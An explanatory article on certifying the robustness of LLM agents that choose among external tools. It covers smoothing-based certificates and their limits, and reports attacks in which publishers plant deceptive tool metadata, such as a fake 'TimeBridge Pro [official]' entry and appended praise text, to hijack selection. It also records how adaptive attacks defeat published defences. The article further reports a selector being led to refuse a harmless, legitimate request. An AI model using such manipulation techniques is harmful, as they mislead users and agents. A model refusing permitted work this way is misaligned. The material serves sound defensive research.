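# Certified robustness for language-model pipelines that choose among external tools

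## What a robustness certificate promises, and how a model picks a tool

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model reads a request, picks software tools to carry it out and acts on what those tools return. Certified robustness is a branch of machine-learning research that seeks to prove that a system keeps behaving correctly when someone tampers with its input. Researchers developed most of its methods on image classifiers, where tampering means changing pixels. An agent that picks from a public list of tools faces a different kind of tampering, because strangers write part of what the model reads. A robustness certificate for such an agent is a proof, or a bound with a stated confidence, that the agent keeps behaving correctly for every input in a declared set or across a declared distribution of inputs.

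Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, ran a case that shows what such a certificate has to deal with. The request was "Book a meeting room for tomorrow at 3 pm", and the pool of 300 tools included calendar.book_room, which does the job. A second language model acted as an outside publisher. In each round it added five entries of its own, under instructions to make them look more appealing than the real tool. One of them, TimeBridge Pro [official], was described as "the enterprise-grade, verified room-booking solution (v2)" but had no code behind it. The model choosing the tool, a small open-weight model (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters), picked TimeBridge Pro in nine rounds out of ten.

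### From the request to the next action

The publisher of such an entry fills in the same fields as every honest publisher, without breaking into any system. The agent then selects the tool through its usual process.

That machinery starts from a pool of M tools. Each tool comes with metadata written by its publisher: a name, a description, a privilege level and an argument schema, which is a machine-readable list of the inputs the tool accepts. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 and that lets servers offer tools to language-model applications. Under the protocol, a server can also supply a display title and annotations about a tool's behaviour, and it can change its list of tools after a user has looked at it. Tool names need to be unique only within one server, so two servers may each offer a tool called "search",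 and the servers themselves may share a name. The protocol advises against the spaces and brackets in "TimeBridge Pro [official]" but does not forbid them, and the title and description can contain any text. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification therefore specifies that applications should distrust descriptions of tool behaviour unless they come from a trusted server, but it gives no method for choosing a tool without reading them.

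A pool of hundreds or thousands of tools is usually too large to put in front of the model, so a retriever narrows it down. For a query u, the retriever gives every tool t a score s(u, t) and passes on the N highest-scoring tools, called the slate, without adding any text of its own. In the booking case N was 10. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) describes the common way to compute the score, in which one encoder turns the query into a vector, another does the same for the tool's documentation, and the score is the similarity of the two vectors. For a given query, the score therefore depends on the publisher's wording, and a publisher who can guess how people phrase a request can write documentation that resembles it.

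The selector, a language model, then reads the slate and names one tool from it. Its prompt mixes the developer's instructions, the user's query and text from as many as N publishers, so one publisher's text can affect how the selector treats everyone else's tools. In another case that Yeon and colleagues record, the user asked for an analysis of a data file, and a tool added by the attacker carried a warning that it might expose personal data. The selector then refused the request altogether, even though the attacker's tool never ran and a harmless, suitable tool was available.

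The selector receives each tool's metadata but not its code. It cannot distinguish two tools with identical metadata, even if they behave differently when called, so a certificate for the selector alone cannot establish that the chosen tool works. That would require evidence from outside the slate, such as a signature or a test run.

After choosing a tool, the model writes the call's arguments to fit the publisher's schema, so the publisher also decides what information to ask for. The server then runs its code. The 2025 Model Context Protocol specification treats tools as arbitrary code execution and requires the user's explicit consent before any call. This safeguard depends on the user being able to tell TimeBridge Pro from the genuine tool.

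A tool call also returns text from the server: results, links, and error messages that the application should pass to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. An output schema constrains the format of a result but doesn't ensure that its content is true. Even an honest server can pass on hostile text, since a tool that reads email returns whatever the senders wrote. All of this text is added to the prompt from which the model chooses its next action. The protocol's 28 July 2026 release makes the model's reading of results somewhat more important because it removes sessions at the protocol level. When a server has to remember something between calls, the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement recommends that a tool return an identifier and that the model pass it back as an argument.

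Users also combine tools from several servers in one session, and the combination can be dangerous even when no single server is dangerous alone. A March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog reports one reader's suggestion that tools be labeled for three properties (access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send data out) and that the software never allow all three in one run.

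### The four parts of a certificate

Every certificate specifies a system, a property, a set or distribution of inputs, and a confidence level. The system may be the selector alone, the retriever and selector together, or the whole agent with its calls. The property, also called a specification, is a declared condition such as "the selected tool can book a room" or "the selected tool needs no administrator rights". *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the assumptions about the attacker as part of the defence, because without them no experiment could properly contradict the claim.

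*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certifies "a GPT-4o safety detector" to an average radius of 2.02 on AdvBench, a collection of harmful prompts. The system is GPT-4o used as a detector of harmful requests, inside a wrapper that replaces random pieces of the prompt and averages the verdicts (a technique called smoothing). The certificate does not cover the GPT-4o chatbot. The property is that the averaged verdict stays above a threshold. The set contains every prompt that differs from the original in at most a certain number of tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads text. The radius of 2.02 is the average of the largest number for which the proof works. Nobody can compute an average over random replacements exactly, so certificates of this type generally rest on samples and hold with a stated level of confidence. *SoK*,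 a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), gives 99.9 per cent as a typical level. The certificate no longer applies if the number of tokens changes, or if the attacker inserts a new document instead of altering the prompt.

Three sorts of guarantee recur in the literature on agents.

A worst-case certificate covers every input in a declared set, including any that an attacker chooses. The set can consist of altered training data rather than altered prompts. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), for example, certifies tool calls against a limited number of poisoned training examples, but not against changes to the text of the tools.

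A sampling certificate bounds, with a stated confidence, how often a system succeeds on inputs drawn from a declared distribution. Yeon and colleagues compute one for tool selection that gives an upper bound on the success rate with 95 per cent confidence. It can therefore provide evidence that a system is weak, but not that it is safe.

A guarantee from system design relies on ordinary code around the model that blocks certain actions no matter what the model outputs. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026), for example, a gateway limits which tools are visible and checks the selected tool against the authorised request. If it cannot bound the effects, it refuses or asks for clarification. A deceptive tool may still get through if it is authorised and fits the request.

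TimeBridge Pro would be a tool of exactly that description wherever a registry lets it in and the user has authorised room-booking tools.

### Four accuracy figures for the same 100 queries

Robustness evaluations report several percentages that look alike. Suppose a test has 100 booking queries. For each query, the evaluator specifies a perturbation set, which is the set of inputs the attacker may produce. Here it contains the original tool pool and every pool made by adding up to five tools with any metadata. The corruption budget k, the maximum number of tools the attacker controls, is five.

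Clean accuracy is the share of queries that the agent handles correctly on the original pool. Accuracy under attack is the share it handles correctly against the attacks that the evaluator actually ran. Robust accuracy is the share it handles correctly under the worst input in the perturbation set. With B(xᵢ) for the perturbation set of query i and f for the agent, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\,f(x)\text{ is correct for every }x\in B(x_i)\,\right].$$

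Certified accuracy is the share of queries for which the model's output is correct and has been proved to stay correct throughout B(xᵢ). It is easily confused with robust accuracy, which doesn't require a proof. *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, a conference tutorial (Delattre and Cao, 2025), gives essentially the formula above under the name "certified robust accuracy". The formula itself defines robust accuracy, and the tutorial includes the proof requirement only through the word "provably" in the accompanying sentence.

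| Measure | Queries out of 100 | How the evaluator gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 83 | Runs the agent on the original pool |
| Accuracy under attack | 58 | Runs two attacks on those 83; the first breaks 16, the second 9 more |
| Robust accuracy | Between 31 and 58 | Cannot measure it directly |
| Certified accuracy | 31 | Runs a proof method on each query |

The definitions imply that certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack. Each of the 31 certified queries has a proof that covers every pool in its set, so each counts as robust. Each robust query survives every pool in its set, including those the two attacks built. This ordering is guaranteed only if the attacks stay inside the set. An attack that adds six tools may well defeat a certified query without contradicting the certificate, which covers only five added tools.

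Robust accuracy is also no higher than clean accuracy, because the set includes the original pool, so a query that fails on that pool can't count as a robust success. If the evaluator left the original pool out, robust accuracy could be higher. A query might fail on the original pool but succeed on every altered one, for example because each permitted addition pushes a confusing but honest tool off the slate.

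Under the definition that Li and colleagues use, a probabilistic proof method, which relies on sampling, may wrongly certify a non-robust input with a small probability α. At α = 0.001, a test of 100 queries would contain at most 0.1 false certificates on average, so the lower bound of 31 holds only at some confidence level. Selectors usually make random choices too, so the same prompt can yield different tools on different runs. The chain of inequalities then holds only if the evaluator first defines "correct", for instance as the majority verdict over many runs.

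That leaves 27 queries that no attack broke and no proof covered. If the true robust accuracy were 44, 13 of these queries would be safe but unproven, and the other 14 would fail under some set of added tools that nobody has written yet. As Li and colleagues stress, a query without a certificate is not necessarily vulnerable, because the proof method may be too loose. Methods that settle every case exist for neural networks, but the problem is NP-complete, and they did not scale to networks of ordinary size even for images.

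### What a failed attack leaves open

An attack is a search for a counterexample, and anyone can check one that it finds. If the search fails, the evaluator knows only that this attack found nothing within its budget. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) points out that, for image classifiers, a stronger attack may still find an example within the permitted distance.

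Random testing is also poor at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting the failure, so in practice the system looks the same as one that never fails. But an attacker does not pick inputs at random and may choose the bad input deliberately. They therefore call robustness a negative goal, meaning that the defender has to show that no attack works.

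Published defences have often failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence or refined using the system's responses. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran such attacks on 12 recent defences for language models, most of which had shown attack success near zero in their original evaluations. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that a standard suite of attacks beat one image defence in 52 per cent of cases, while an adaptive attack beat it in over 85 per cent.

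An attack sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the defence. Chen and colleagues attacked a model protected by a filter for improbable text and succeeded on 88.0 per cent of prompts. When they repeated the attack against the same defence without making sure that the text split into the same tokens during the search and the final test, success fell to 9.3 per cent. An evaluator who saw only the second figure would have overrated the defence. Against defences that randomise the input, even their full attack left between 62 and 88 per cent of prompts apparently safe. They suspect that the true figure is much lower. They argue that twenty added tokens are enough to change what a prompt means, and that the randomness mostly hampers the search. They have not measured this, and further runs of the same attack could not settle it.

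Evaluators can at least test the attack. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* proposes building a version of the defence that is vulnerable by construction and running the attack on it. An attack that fails on this version is too weak to support any claim about the original defence. Success is only a minimum check, and a different attack may still break the original.

A worst-case certificate replaces the search with a bound. For a classifier that gives each answer a score, Li and colleagues define the margin of the right answer y₀ over a rival y′ as

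$$\mathcal{M}(y_0,y')=\min_{x\in B(x_0)}\left(f(x)_{y_0}-f(x)_{y'}\right),$$

the smallest lead that y₀ keeps anywhere in the perturbation set. If a proof shows that this minimum is above zero for every rival, then no input in the set changes the answer, including inputs from attacks that nobody has invented. An image classifier has a fixed list of rivals. In the booking case the attacker writes the rivals, so the minimum has to run over every entry that a publisher could have submitted in place of TimeBridge Pro.

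## Randomized smoothing, from image pixels to words

Exact methods cannot compute that minimum for a network as large as a language model, and the defender often has no access to the model's weights. Randomized smoothing avoids both problems by certifying a program wrapped around the model instead of the model itself. The program makes many randomly altered copies of the input, runs the model on each copy and uses the average answer. A proof then bounds how far an attacker can move that average. The proof uses the known distribution of the random changes and requires no knowledge of the model's internals, so it also applies to a model that the defender can only query over the internet.

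### Gaussian noise on images

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave the image method its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Their wrapper adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel and returns the class the classifier picks most often across noisy copies. Let p_A be the probability that the classifier picks this class on a noisy copy.

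Now suppose that an attacker moves the image by a distance d (the ordinary Euclidean distance, taken over all pixel values). The noisy copies of the attacked image form the same bell-shaped cloud as before, shifted by d. If σ is large compared with d, the two clouds overlap heavily, and most noisy copies could have come from either image. The top class therefore keeps a share of the votes of at least

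$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The top class keeps its majority as long as this value exceeds one half, which gives a certified radius of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. The lowest possible vote share is 0.63 at a distance of 1 and falls to one half at 1.16. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker spreads the change evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, a distance of 1.16 changes each value by 0.003, less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

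The formula is derived from the worst case, because the defender knows only the total probability p_A of the noisy images the classifier gets right, not which images they are. In the worst case, the classifier is right on the images that are likely under the original cloud and unlikely under the shifted one. For Gaussian noise, these images fill one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of the attack. That side has probability p_A under the original cloud. Shifting the cloud by d moves its centre d/σ standard deviations closer to the boundary, which leaves the probability given by the expression above.

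In practice the defender estimates p_A from samples and uses a lower confidence bound instead of the estimate. This is valid because a smaller p_A can only shrink the radius. However, the number of samples limits the radius that can be certified. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same class, the bound at 99.9 per cent confidence is only 0.9931, and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 1.23. If all of 100,000 copies get the same class, the radius is 1.91, so using a hundred times as many samples increases the radius by about half.

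Although R is proportional to σ, more noise does not always give a larger radius, because it also obscures the image and can lower p_A. In the example above, doubling σ to 1 increases the radius only if p_A stays above 0.88.

### Masking words

Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for text, because tokens are discrete. A wrapper for text can instead replace randomly chosen tokens with a blank marker, called a mask. Chen and colleagues derive the certificate for a wrapper that masks each token independently with probability β.

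Suppose that the attacker substitutes d tokens of the prompt. With probability βᵈ the wrapper happens to mask all d of these positions. The original prompt and the attacked one then leave the same text behind, and the model's votes on that text are the same in both cases. With the remaining probability, 1 − βᵈ, at least one of the attacker's tokens is visible. The proof knows nothing about how the model treats such copies, so it assumes the worst: the original prompt won every one of these votes and the attacked prompt loses them all. If g(x′) is the smoothed value of the attacked prompt, meaning the average share of correct votes, then

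$$g(x')\;\ge\;p_A-\left(1-\beta^{d}\right).$$

The certificate holds if the right-hand side is at least a threshold τ. Solving for d gives the certified radius, the largest whole number no greater than log(1 − p_A + τ) / log β.

With p_A = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, the correct answer has to keep half of the votes, so the defender needs βᵈ to be at least 0.55. If the wrapper masks 90 per cent of tokens, 0.9⁵ is 0.59 and the bound is 0.54 after five substitutions. It falls to 0.48 after six, so the certified radius is five. If the wrapper masks 50 per cent, a single substitution lowers the bound to 0.45, so the certified radius is zero.

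Heavy masking looks better in these numbers only because p_A is held fixed. The table shows what masking would leave of the nine-word request "Book a meeting room for tomorrow at 3 pm", counting each word as one token.

| Masking rate | Substitutions certified if p_A = 0.95 | Words left, on average | Chance that no word is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 4.5 | 0.2% |
| 70% | 1 | 2.7 | 4% |
| 80% | 2 | 1.8 | 13% |
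| 90% | 5 | 0.9 | 39% |

A wrapper could mask words of this request and leave the slate of tools unchanged. At a masking rate of 90 per cent, the selector would receive an empty request in 39 per cent of copies. It has to treat all empty requests alike, so unless its default choice is room booking, p_A cannot exceed 0.61 and the certified radius falls from five to one. A p_A of 0.95 under such heavy masking is realistic only for long and repetitive texts, such as a film review in which almost any handful of words reveals the verdict.

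A higher β trades clean accuracy for radius. It certifies more substitutions on the inputs that the smoothed model still gets right, but the model gets fewer inputs right. An evaluator who reports only the average radius on those correct inputs can hide the drop in accuracy.

### Why the bound is a knapsack problem

Chen and colleagues treat masking, Gaussian noise and other kinds of randomness as versions of the knapsack problem, in which one chooses items with a given total weight to get the best total value. Here the items are all the altered copies the wrapper could produce. A copy's weight is its probability when the wrapper starts from the original prompt, and its value is its probability when the wrapper starts from the attacked one. A model that fits the measurement answers correctly on copies whose weights add up to p_A. The worst such model is the one whose correctly answered copies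 have the smallest total value.

A greedy rule finds the selection with the lowest total value by sorting the copies by their ratio of value to weight and taking them from the lowest ratio upwards until the weights add up to p_A. No other selection can do better, because if one included a copy with a high ratio and left out a copy with a lower one, shifting a little weight from the first to the second would reduce the total value. The last copy may count in part, which corresponds to a model that answers correctly on it only some of the time.

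Masking produces only two ratios. Copies in which an original word is visible at an attacked position have ratio zero, because the attacked prompt cannot produce them. Copies in which all d positions are blank have ratio one. In the example with 90 per cent masking and five substitutions, the first group has a total weight of 0.41. The greedy rule takes all of that group first, which adds nothing to the bound, and then takes the remaining 0.54 from the second group, which counts in full. This reproduces the bound of 0.54. For Gaussian noise, the ratio rises steadily in the direction of the attack, so the greedy rule selects everything on one side of a flat boundary and gives the image formula.

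The same method handles a wrapper that replaces tokens with random other tokens from the vocabulary. For a given p_A, random replacement certifies at least as much as masking at any practical noise rate, because adding further randomness to masked copies can produce the randomly replaced ones. This advantage vanishes as the vocabulary grows, and language models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens. How well the model copes with each kind of damage matters more in practice. Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model used to detect harmful requests, reached an average radius of 1.82 tokens with masking and 1.54 with random replacement.

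Chen and colleagues call their bound "black-box tight", meaning that no method can prove a higher minimum if p_A is the only known fact about the model. This is because the greedy solution is itself a possible model that has this p_A and falls to the minimum. Proving larger radii for the same p_A would therefore require more information about the model. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring the average answer on several related prompts and adding each result as a further constraint, but they have not worked out how to solve the resulting problem efficiently. They also derive a version for models that only answer yes or no, which can give a better bound, but the computation may grow exponentially, and none of their reported radii use it.

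A certificate that is tight in this sense can still be far below the actual model's robustness. Under masking, the worst case in the proof is a model that answers correctly mainly when an original word is visible at one of the attacked positions, and few real classifiers behave like that. The bound also depends only on how many tokens the attacker changes, so replacing "not" counts the same as replacing "the".

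### The measured radii and their settings

The average radius of 2.02 tokens for the GPT-4o detector comes from 50 AdvBench requests. Chen and colleagues drew one million samples per request, and the wrapper replaced each token with a different random token with probability 0.1. The 99 per cent confidence level applies to each request separately. Masking tokens instead of replacing them at random gave an average of 2.00. The small open model Vicuna-7B averaged 1.02 with random replacement.

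These figures are much better than those in the worked example, where even 50 per cent masking certified nothing, because this detector uses a far lower threshold. The example required half of the votes, whereas this detector raises the alarm once its average verdict reaches 0.000046, or roughly when one copy in 22,000 looks harmful. The bound for two substitutions at a masking rate of 10 per cent, p_A − 0.99, therefore only has to reach 0.000046.

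When Chen and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.1 in six of their test settings, the average radius fell to zero. For masking, this follows from the formula alone, because a single substitution lowers the bound to p_A − 0.9. That bound reaches 0.1 only if p_A is exactly 1, which no finite sample can establish.

A very low threshold can make sense for a detector, where a missed attack may do more harm than a false alarm. Chen and colleagues chose theirs by testing the detector on harmless prompts from MTBench, a set of ordinary chat questions, and they caution that this is not an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate. A tool selector can't use such a low threshold, because if one copy in 22,000 were enough to select calendar.book_room, it would also be enough to select TimeBridge Pro. Choosing one tool from a list requires something close to a majority, and at that threshold the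 token radii shrink to those of the worked example.

The figure of 6.41 tokens for Llama-3-8B applies when the attacker adds text after the request. The wrapper leaves the first ten tokens of the prompt untouched, appends 20 repetitions of a padding string, and replaces each token after the first ten with probability 0.25. The certificate covers substitutions inside this padded region, but not an added suffix of arbitrary length.

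The larger number is due in good part to AdvBench requests being short. The ten protected tokens contain much of each request, so the detector can still recognise it when the rest is noisy. With masking, the average radius was 6.57, close to the maximum of 7 that the formula allows for any detector at this noise rate, threshold and sample size. The average rose to 12.35 at a masking rate of 50 per cent. At 100 per cent it was infinite, because the wrapper masks everything after the tenth token, including the attacker's text. Chen and colleagues warn that an infinite radius can mislead, because a short suffix may change what the request means.

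Sampling one million copies of each of 50 requests takes 50 million model calls for a single setting. With 10,000 samples per request and the same success rates, masking's average radius across the six test settings would have dropped from 1.64 to 1.39. The detector also needs many samples. Its threshold is so low that it needs about 100,000 copies without a single harmful verdict before it can clear a harmless prompt with 99 per cent confidence.

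Neither radius covers insertions or deletions, because Chen and colleagues compare two prompts position by position. A word inserted at the front shifts every later token, so it counts as a change at nearly every position.

### Deleting tokens instead of masking them

A wrapper that randomly deletes tokens avoids the problem of shifted positions. If it deletes each token independently with probability p, it has probability pᵏ of deleting all k tokens that an attacker inserted. The remaining text then has the same distribution as the original text after random deletion. If p_A is the wrapper's probability of giving the correct answer on the original text, its probability on the attacked text is therefore at least pᵏ × p_A. With p = 0.9 and p_A = 0.95, the correct answer keeps its majority after up to six insertions.

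For d substitutions the bound is p_A − (1 − pᵈ), the same as the masking formula apart from a negligible correction. An attacker who only removes tokens is much weaker, so with the same numbers, the certificate would cover 21 removals from a long enough text. But the certificate has to hold for the worst mix of edits, so the radius is five, as with masking. Deletion therefore certifies as many substitutions as masking does, and also covers insertions and removals. The total number of such edits between two texts is their edit distance.

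Earlier deletion methods used one rate for all texts, although the best rate depends on length, since a longer text can lose a larger share of its words and remain recognisable. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect for masking with Llama-3-8B. On the original AdvBench requests, a masking rate of 10 per cent gave a larger average radius than 25 per cent (1.82 against 1.44). When they repeated each request five times to make a longer prompt, the 25 per cent rate gave the larger radius (6.84 against 3.88).

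Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore let the deletion rate grow with the length n of the text:

$$\psi(n)=\max\!\left(p_{\min},\;1-\frac{k}{n}\right).$$

This rule leaves about k tokens on average from any text above a certain length. With k = 20, the wrapper deletes 80 per cent of a 100-token text and 95 per cent of a 400-token one. The proof becomes harder because an attacker who inserts words also changes the deletion rate. Huang and colleagues handle this by going through every combination of insertions, removals and substitutions up to a given total and solving a small knapsack problem for each.

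The tests covered four classification tasks: two on different kinds of review, one on spam and one on unreliable news. They used RoBERTa, a language model much smaller than the ones that run agents. The average certified radius was more than 50 per cent larger than with earlier methods, and clean accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. The gains were largest for long texts. Each text required 5,000 model calls, 1,000 for the prediction and 4,000 for the certificate.

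Huang and colleagues also report that the number of texts covered by the median certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That corresponds to only about five more edits, because with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a text of a few hundred, each further edit multiplies the number of covered texts by a factor in the millions. They acknowledge that edit distance is only a syntactic stand-in for similarity of meaning.

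### Filling the gaps with synonyms

Another way to keep p_A high is to repair the damaged text before the model reads it. The earlier SelfDenoise method uses a language model to fill in the masked words, which adds many model calls. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a synonym lookup instead. A language model first ranks the input words by importance, and the program keeps a fixed number of them. The program then replaces random words with synonyms, taken mainly from the lexical database WordNet, and groups the resulting sentences by meaning. It keeps only the largest group, and the model's votes on that group decide the answer.

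Their bound resembles the masking bound, except that the program leaves exactly s of the n words in place. If the attacker changes d words, the chance that at least one of them stays in the text is

$$\Delta=1-\binom{n-d}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}.$$

The vote share of any answer can then change by at most γΔ, where γ is the greatest chance that a surviving changed word alters the model's answer. The certificate holds if the top answer leads every rival by more than 2γΔ.

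Using GPT-3.5 and 1,000 altered copies per input, CluCERT achieved an average certified radius of 1.58 words for film-review sentences (the SST-2 dataset), 3.51 for news items (AG News) and 1.16 for school mathematics problems (GSM8K). SelfDenoise reached 1.38, 3.08 and 0.92 on the same data. Without the step that groups sentences by meaning, CluCERT's radii were 1.51, 3.38 and 1.05, so that step accounts for 30 to 46 per cent of the improvement over SelfDenoise, depending on the dataset. CluCERT also took about a seventh of the time that SelfDenoise needed to produce and process the copies.

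The proof depends on assumptions that an attacker could break. Nobody can measure γ directly, because it refers to the worst possible attack. Wang and colleagues set it equal to the vote share of the leading answer, assuming that whether a changed word survives is roughly independent of the model's answer. Attackers tend to change exactly the words the answer depends on, which makes γ larger than assumed. This error is limited, since γ cannot exceed 1 and the vote share is often close to 1 where the certificate matters.

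The synonyms are a more serious problem. The argument holds only if the original and attacked texts become identical once the program has replaced every changed word. A blank mask meets this condition, but a synonym generally doesn't, because the program chooses it based on the word being removed. In Wang and colleagues' own example, an attacker replaces "thoughtful" with "polite" in a sentence about an airline. The two words have different sets of synonyms, so the attacker's choice still affects the text after the replacement.

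The radius also refers to the shortened input. Changing one word in the full text could alter the ranking, and therefore several of the words that the program keeps. The bound also covers votes on all the copies, but the program counts only those in the largest group. Until someone closes these gaps, the CluCERT radii are better read as estimates than as worst-case certificates.

### Fixed tokens and known attacks

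Certified Semantic Smoothing assumes that the attacker cannot change the tokens that give the prompt its structure. The wrapper can then leave those tokens intact and randomize only the rest, which keeps the task readable and p_A high. Chen and colleagues make the same kind of assumption about their ten protected tokens. It is reasonable if the application writes the protected part itself and can keep it separate from everything else. In a slate of tools, the developer's instructions and the field labels would meet that condition, but the tools' names and descriptions would not. A publisher can still write a description that imitates a field label or an instruction. That text would count as ordinary changeable tokens, so the certificate would protect the selector only if the number of changed tokens stayed within the radius.

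SmoothLLM, a defence that Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes random characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote over the model's responses. Its original guarantee assumes that an attack stops working once SmoothLLM has changed more than some number k of the attack's characters. Chen and colleagues point out that this assumption is about the task as a whole, so the guarantee doesn't certify any particular input. They computed a worst-case certificate for the same kind of character noise, again at the threshold of 0.000046 and with a million samples per request. The average radius for the GPT-4o detector was 3.84 characters.

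A later probabilistic certificate for SmoothLLM uses a less strict assumption. It fits curves to measurements of how the success of known attacks declines as the wrapper changes more characters, then uses those curves to calculate the probability that the vote defeats an attack. It needs far fewer model calls per prompt than a million-sample certificate, because the attacks are measured beforehand and the vote only has to produce an answer.

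The defence's estimated success rate depends heavily on the fitted curves. Suppose the wrapper makes ten copies and the defence succeeds if the attack fails on at least six of them. If the fitted curve gives the attack an 80 per cent chance of failing on each copy, the defence succeeds 97 per cent of the time. If a new attack is less sensitive to changed characters and fails on each copy only 60 per cent of the time, the defence succeeds 63 per cent of the time. At 40 per cent per copy, it succeeds 17 per cent of the time. An attacker who knows the defence can search for prompts that still work after random character changes, and curves fitted to earlier attacks give no bound on how successful that search will be.

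## Why a limit on changed words does not describe attacks on tool choice

A certified radius is measured in changes to pixel values, tokens or characters. This measure describes an attacker well if small changes don't alter the right answer, the model still works on noisy copies, and the attacker can only alter an existing input. It also helps if the possible answers are fixed and exactly one is right. Image classification meets these conditions fairly well, but tool choice violates all of them to some degree. Yeon and colleagues argue that tool metadata has no counterpart to the distances used for images, partly because the changes that matter are changes of meaning.

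### One word can change the right tool

In the image example above, a change at the certified radius was too small to alter the label a person would give the picture. In text, even a one-word change can make a different tool the right one, as when "Book" becomes "Cancel" in the nine-word request "Book a meeting room for tomorrow at 3 pm". A certificate of radius one for this request would prove that the selector still chooses the booking tool when the user asks to cancel.

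Chen and colleagues turn this problem into an upper limit that they call the Human Bound. They imagine an oracle, a judge who always reads a prompt correctly. K is the smallest number of token positions whose information someone must remove before the oracle's verdict loses its support. If a request is harmful only because it names both a harmful action and a target, K is two. Since K changes are enough to alter the correct verdict, the largest radius within which the verdict stays the same is

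$$R\le K-1.$$

The same reasoning works for tool choice if K is the smallest number of words whose replacement makes another tool the right one. For the booking request, K is one, so no correct selector can have a certified radius above zero.

The bound limits a real system only if that system agrees with the oracle on every input in the set. A system that ignores the change from "Book" to "Cancel" can have a larger radius, but its certificate then covers wrong answers. Chen and colleagues estimated from their own annotations that K − 1 averaged 2.12 for the 50 AdvBench requests, and they certified an average radius of 2.02 for the GPT-4o detector. If their annotations are about right, a better proof could not have raised that radius much without certifying verdicts that the word changes had made wrong.

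A limit on changed words also excludes some edits that a useful certificate would cover. A publisher can rewrite a tool's whole description without changing what the tool does. The right choice stays the same, but the rewrite counts as dozens of changes and falls far outside the certified radius.

### Noise hides the word that matters

Smoothing also needs the model to work on damaged copies. Chen and colleagues derive a second limit from this, the Bayesian Bound. If the wrapper damages each token with probability β, it damages all K critical tokens with probability βᴷ. If the model always fails when all K are damaged, its success rate on damaged copies, p_A, cannot exceed 1 − βᴷ.

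This cap is severe for a selector that needs half of the votes. Under the masking bound, a single substituted word can cost the right answer a share of 1 − β, so the share that the proof can guarantee is at most

$$(1-\beta^{K})-(1-\beta)=\beta-\beta^{K}.$$

For K = 1, this probability is zero at every masking rate. It never exceeds 0.25 for K = 2, and it peaks at 0.47 for K = 4. It can exceed one half only when K is at least 5, so masking cannot certify even one substitution unless at least five separate words support the request's meaning, and few short requests have that many. A selector that picks the booking tool for any blank request avoids this limit, but only because it would also pick that tool for fully masked cancellation requests.

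A wrapper that adds noise to the tools' own text by scrambling their names can change which tool the model chooses even when nobody is attacking. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared two tools that were identical except that one name ended in "1" and the other in "2", and their selection rates differed drastically.

### The attacker can write a whole entry

Published attacks on tool metadata range from small edits to entirely new tools. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *SEEM*, describe the attack closest to the bounded-edit model. It alters an existing tool's text with synonyms, swapped or deleted words and small misspellings, while keeping the text readable. On a set of science questions, the attack raised Vicuna-7B's use of the target tool from 5 to 99 per cent and Llama-3-8B's from 35 to 95 per cent. Use rose much less for larger models, from 37 to 46 per cent for GPT-3.5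 and from 22 to 30 per cent for GPT-4o.

In these tests, SEEM had a budget of 2,000 for words and another 2,000 for characters. If those figures count edits, they exceed the length of most tool descriptions, so even this attack had no limit close to a certified radius of two.

ToolTweak lets the publisher freely change a tool's name and description, but not its argument schema. Sneh and colleagues chose ten tasks, each with five real tools that could do it, so a selector with no preference would pick each tool 20 per cent of the time. An attacking model rewrote one tool's text over ten rounds, and after each round it received the tool's selection rate over 100 queries. The average selection rate reached 82 per cent for DeepSeek Chat, 74 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B and 34 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. These are the best rates from any round, so they somewhat overstate the attack's effectiveness.

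Sneh and colleagues also tested a much cruder attack, which appended one fixed 29-word passage of praise to the target's description. It beat ToolTweak on five of the six models and reached 89.5 per cent on Grok 3 Mini. The deletion wrapper in the earlier worked example certified only six insertions, far fewer than the 29 used here.

Rewording every description in a neutral style helped against both attacks. On DeepSeek Chat it cut ToolTweak's rate from 82 to 49 per cent, but the rate rose to 60 per cent when the attacker prepared its text to withstand the rewording. Rewording by a language model slightly resembles smoothing, but it gives no certificate because nobody has a bound on how far apart two different descriptions remain after rewording.

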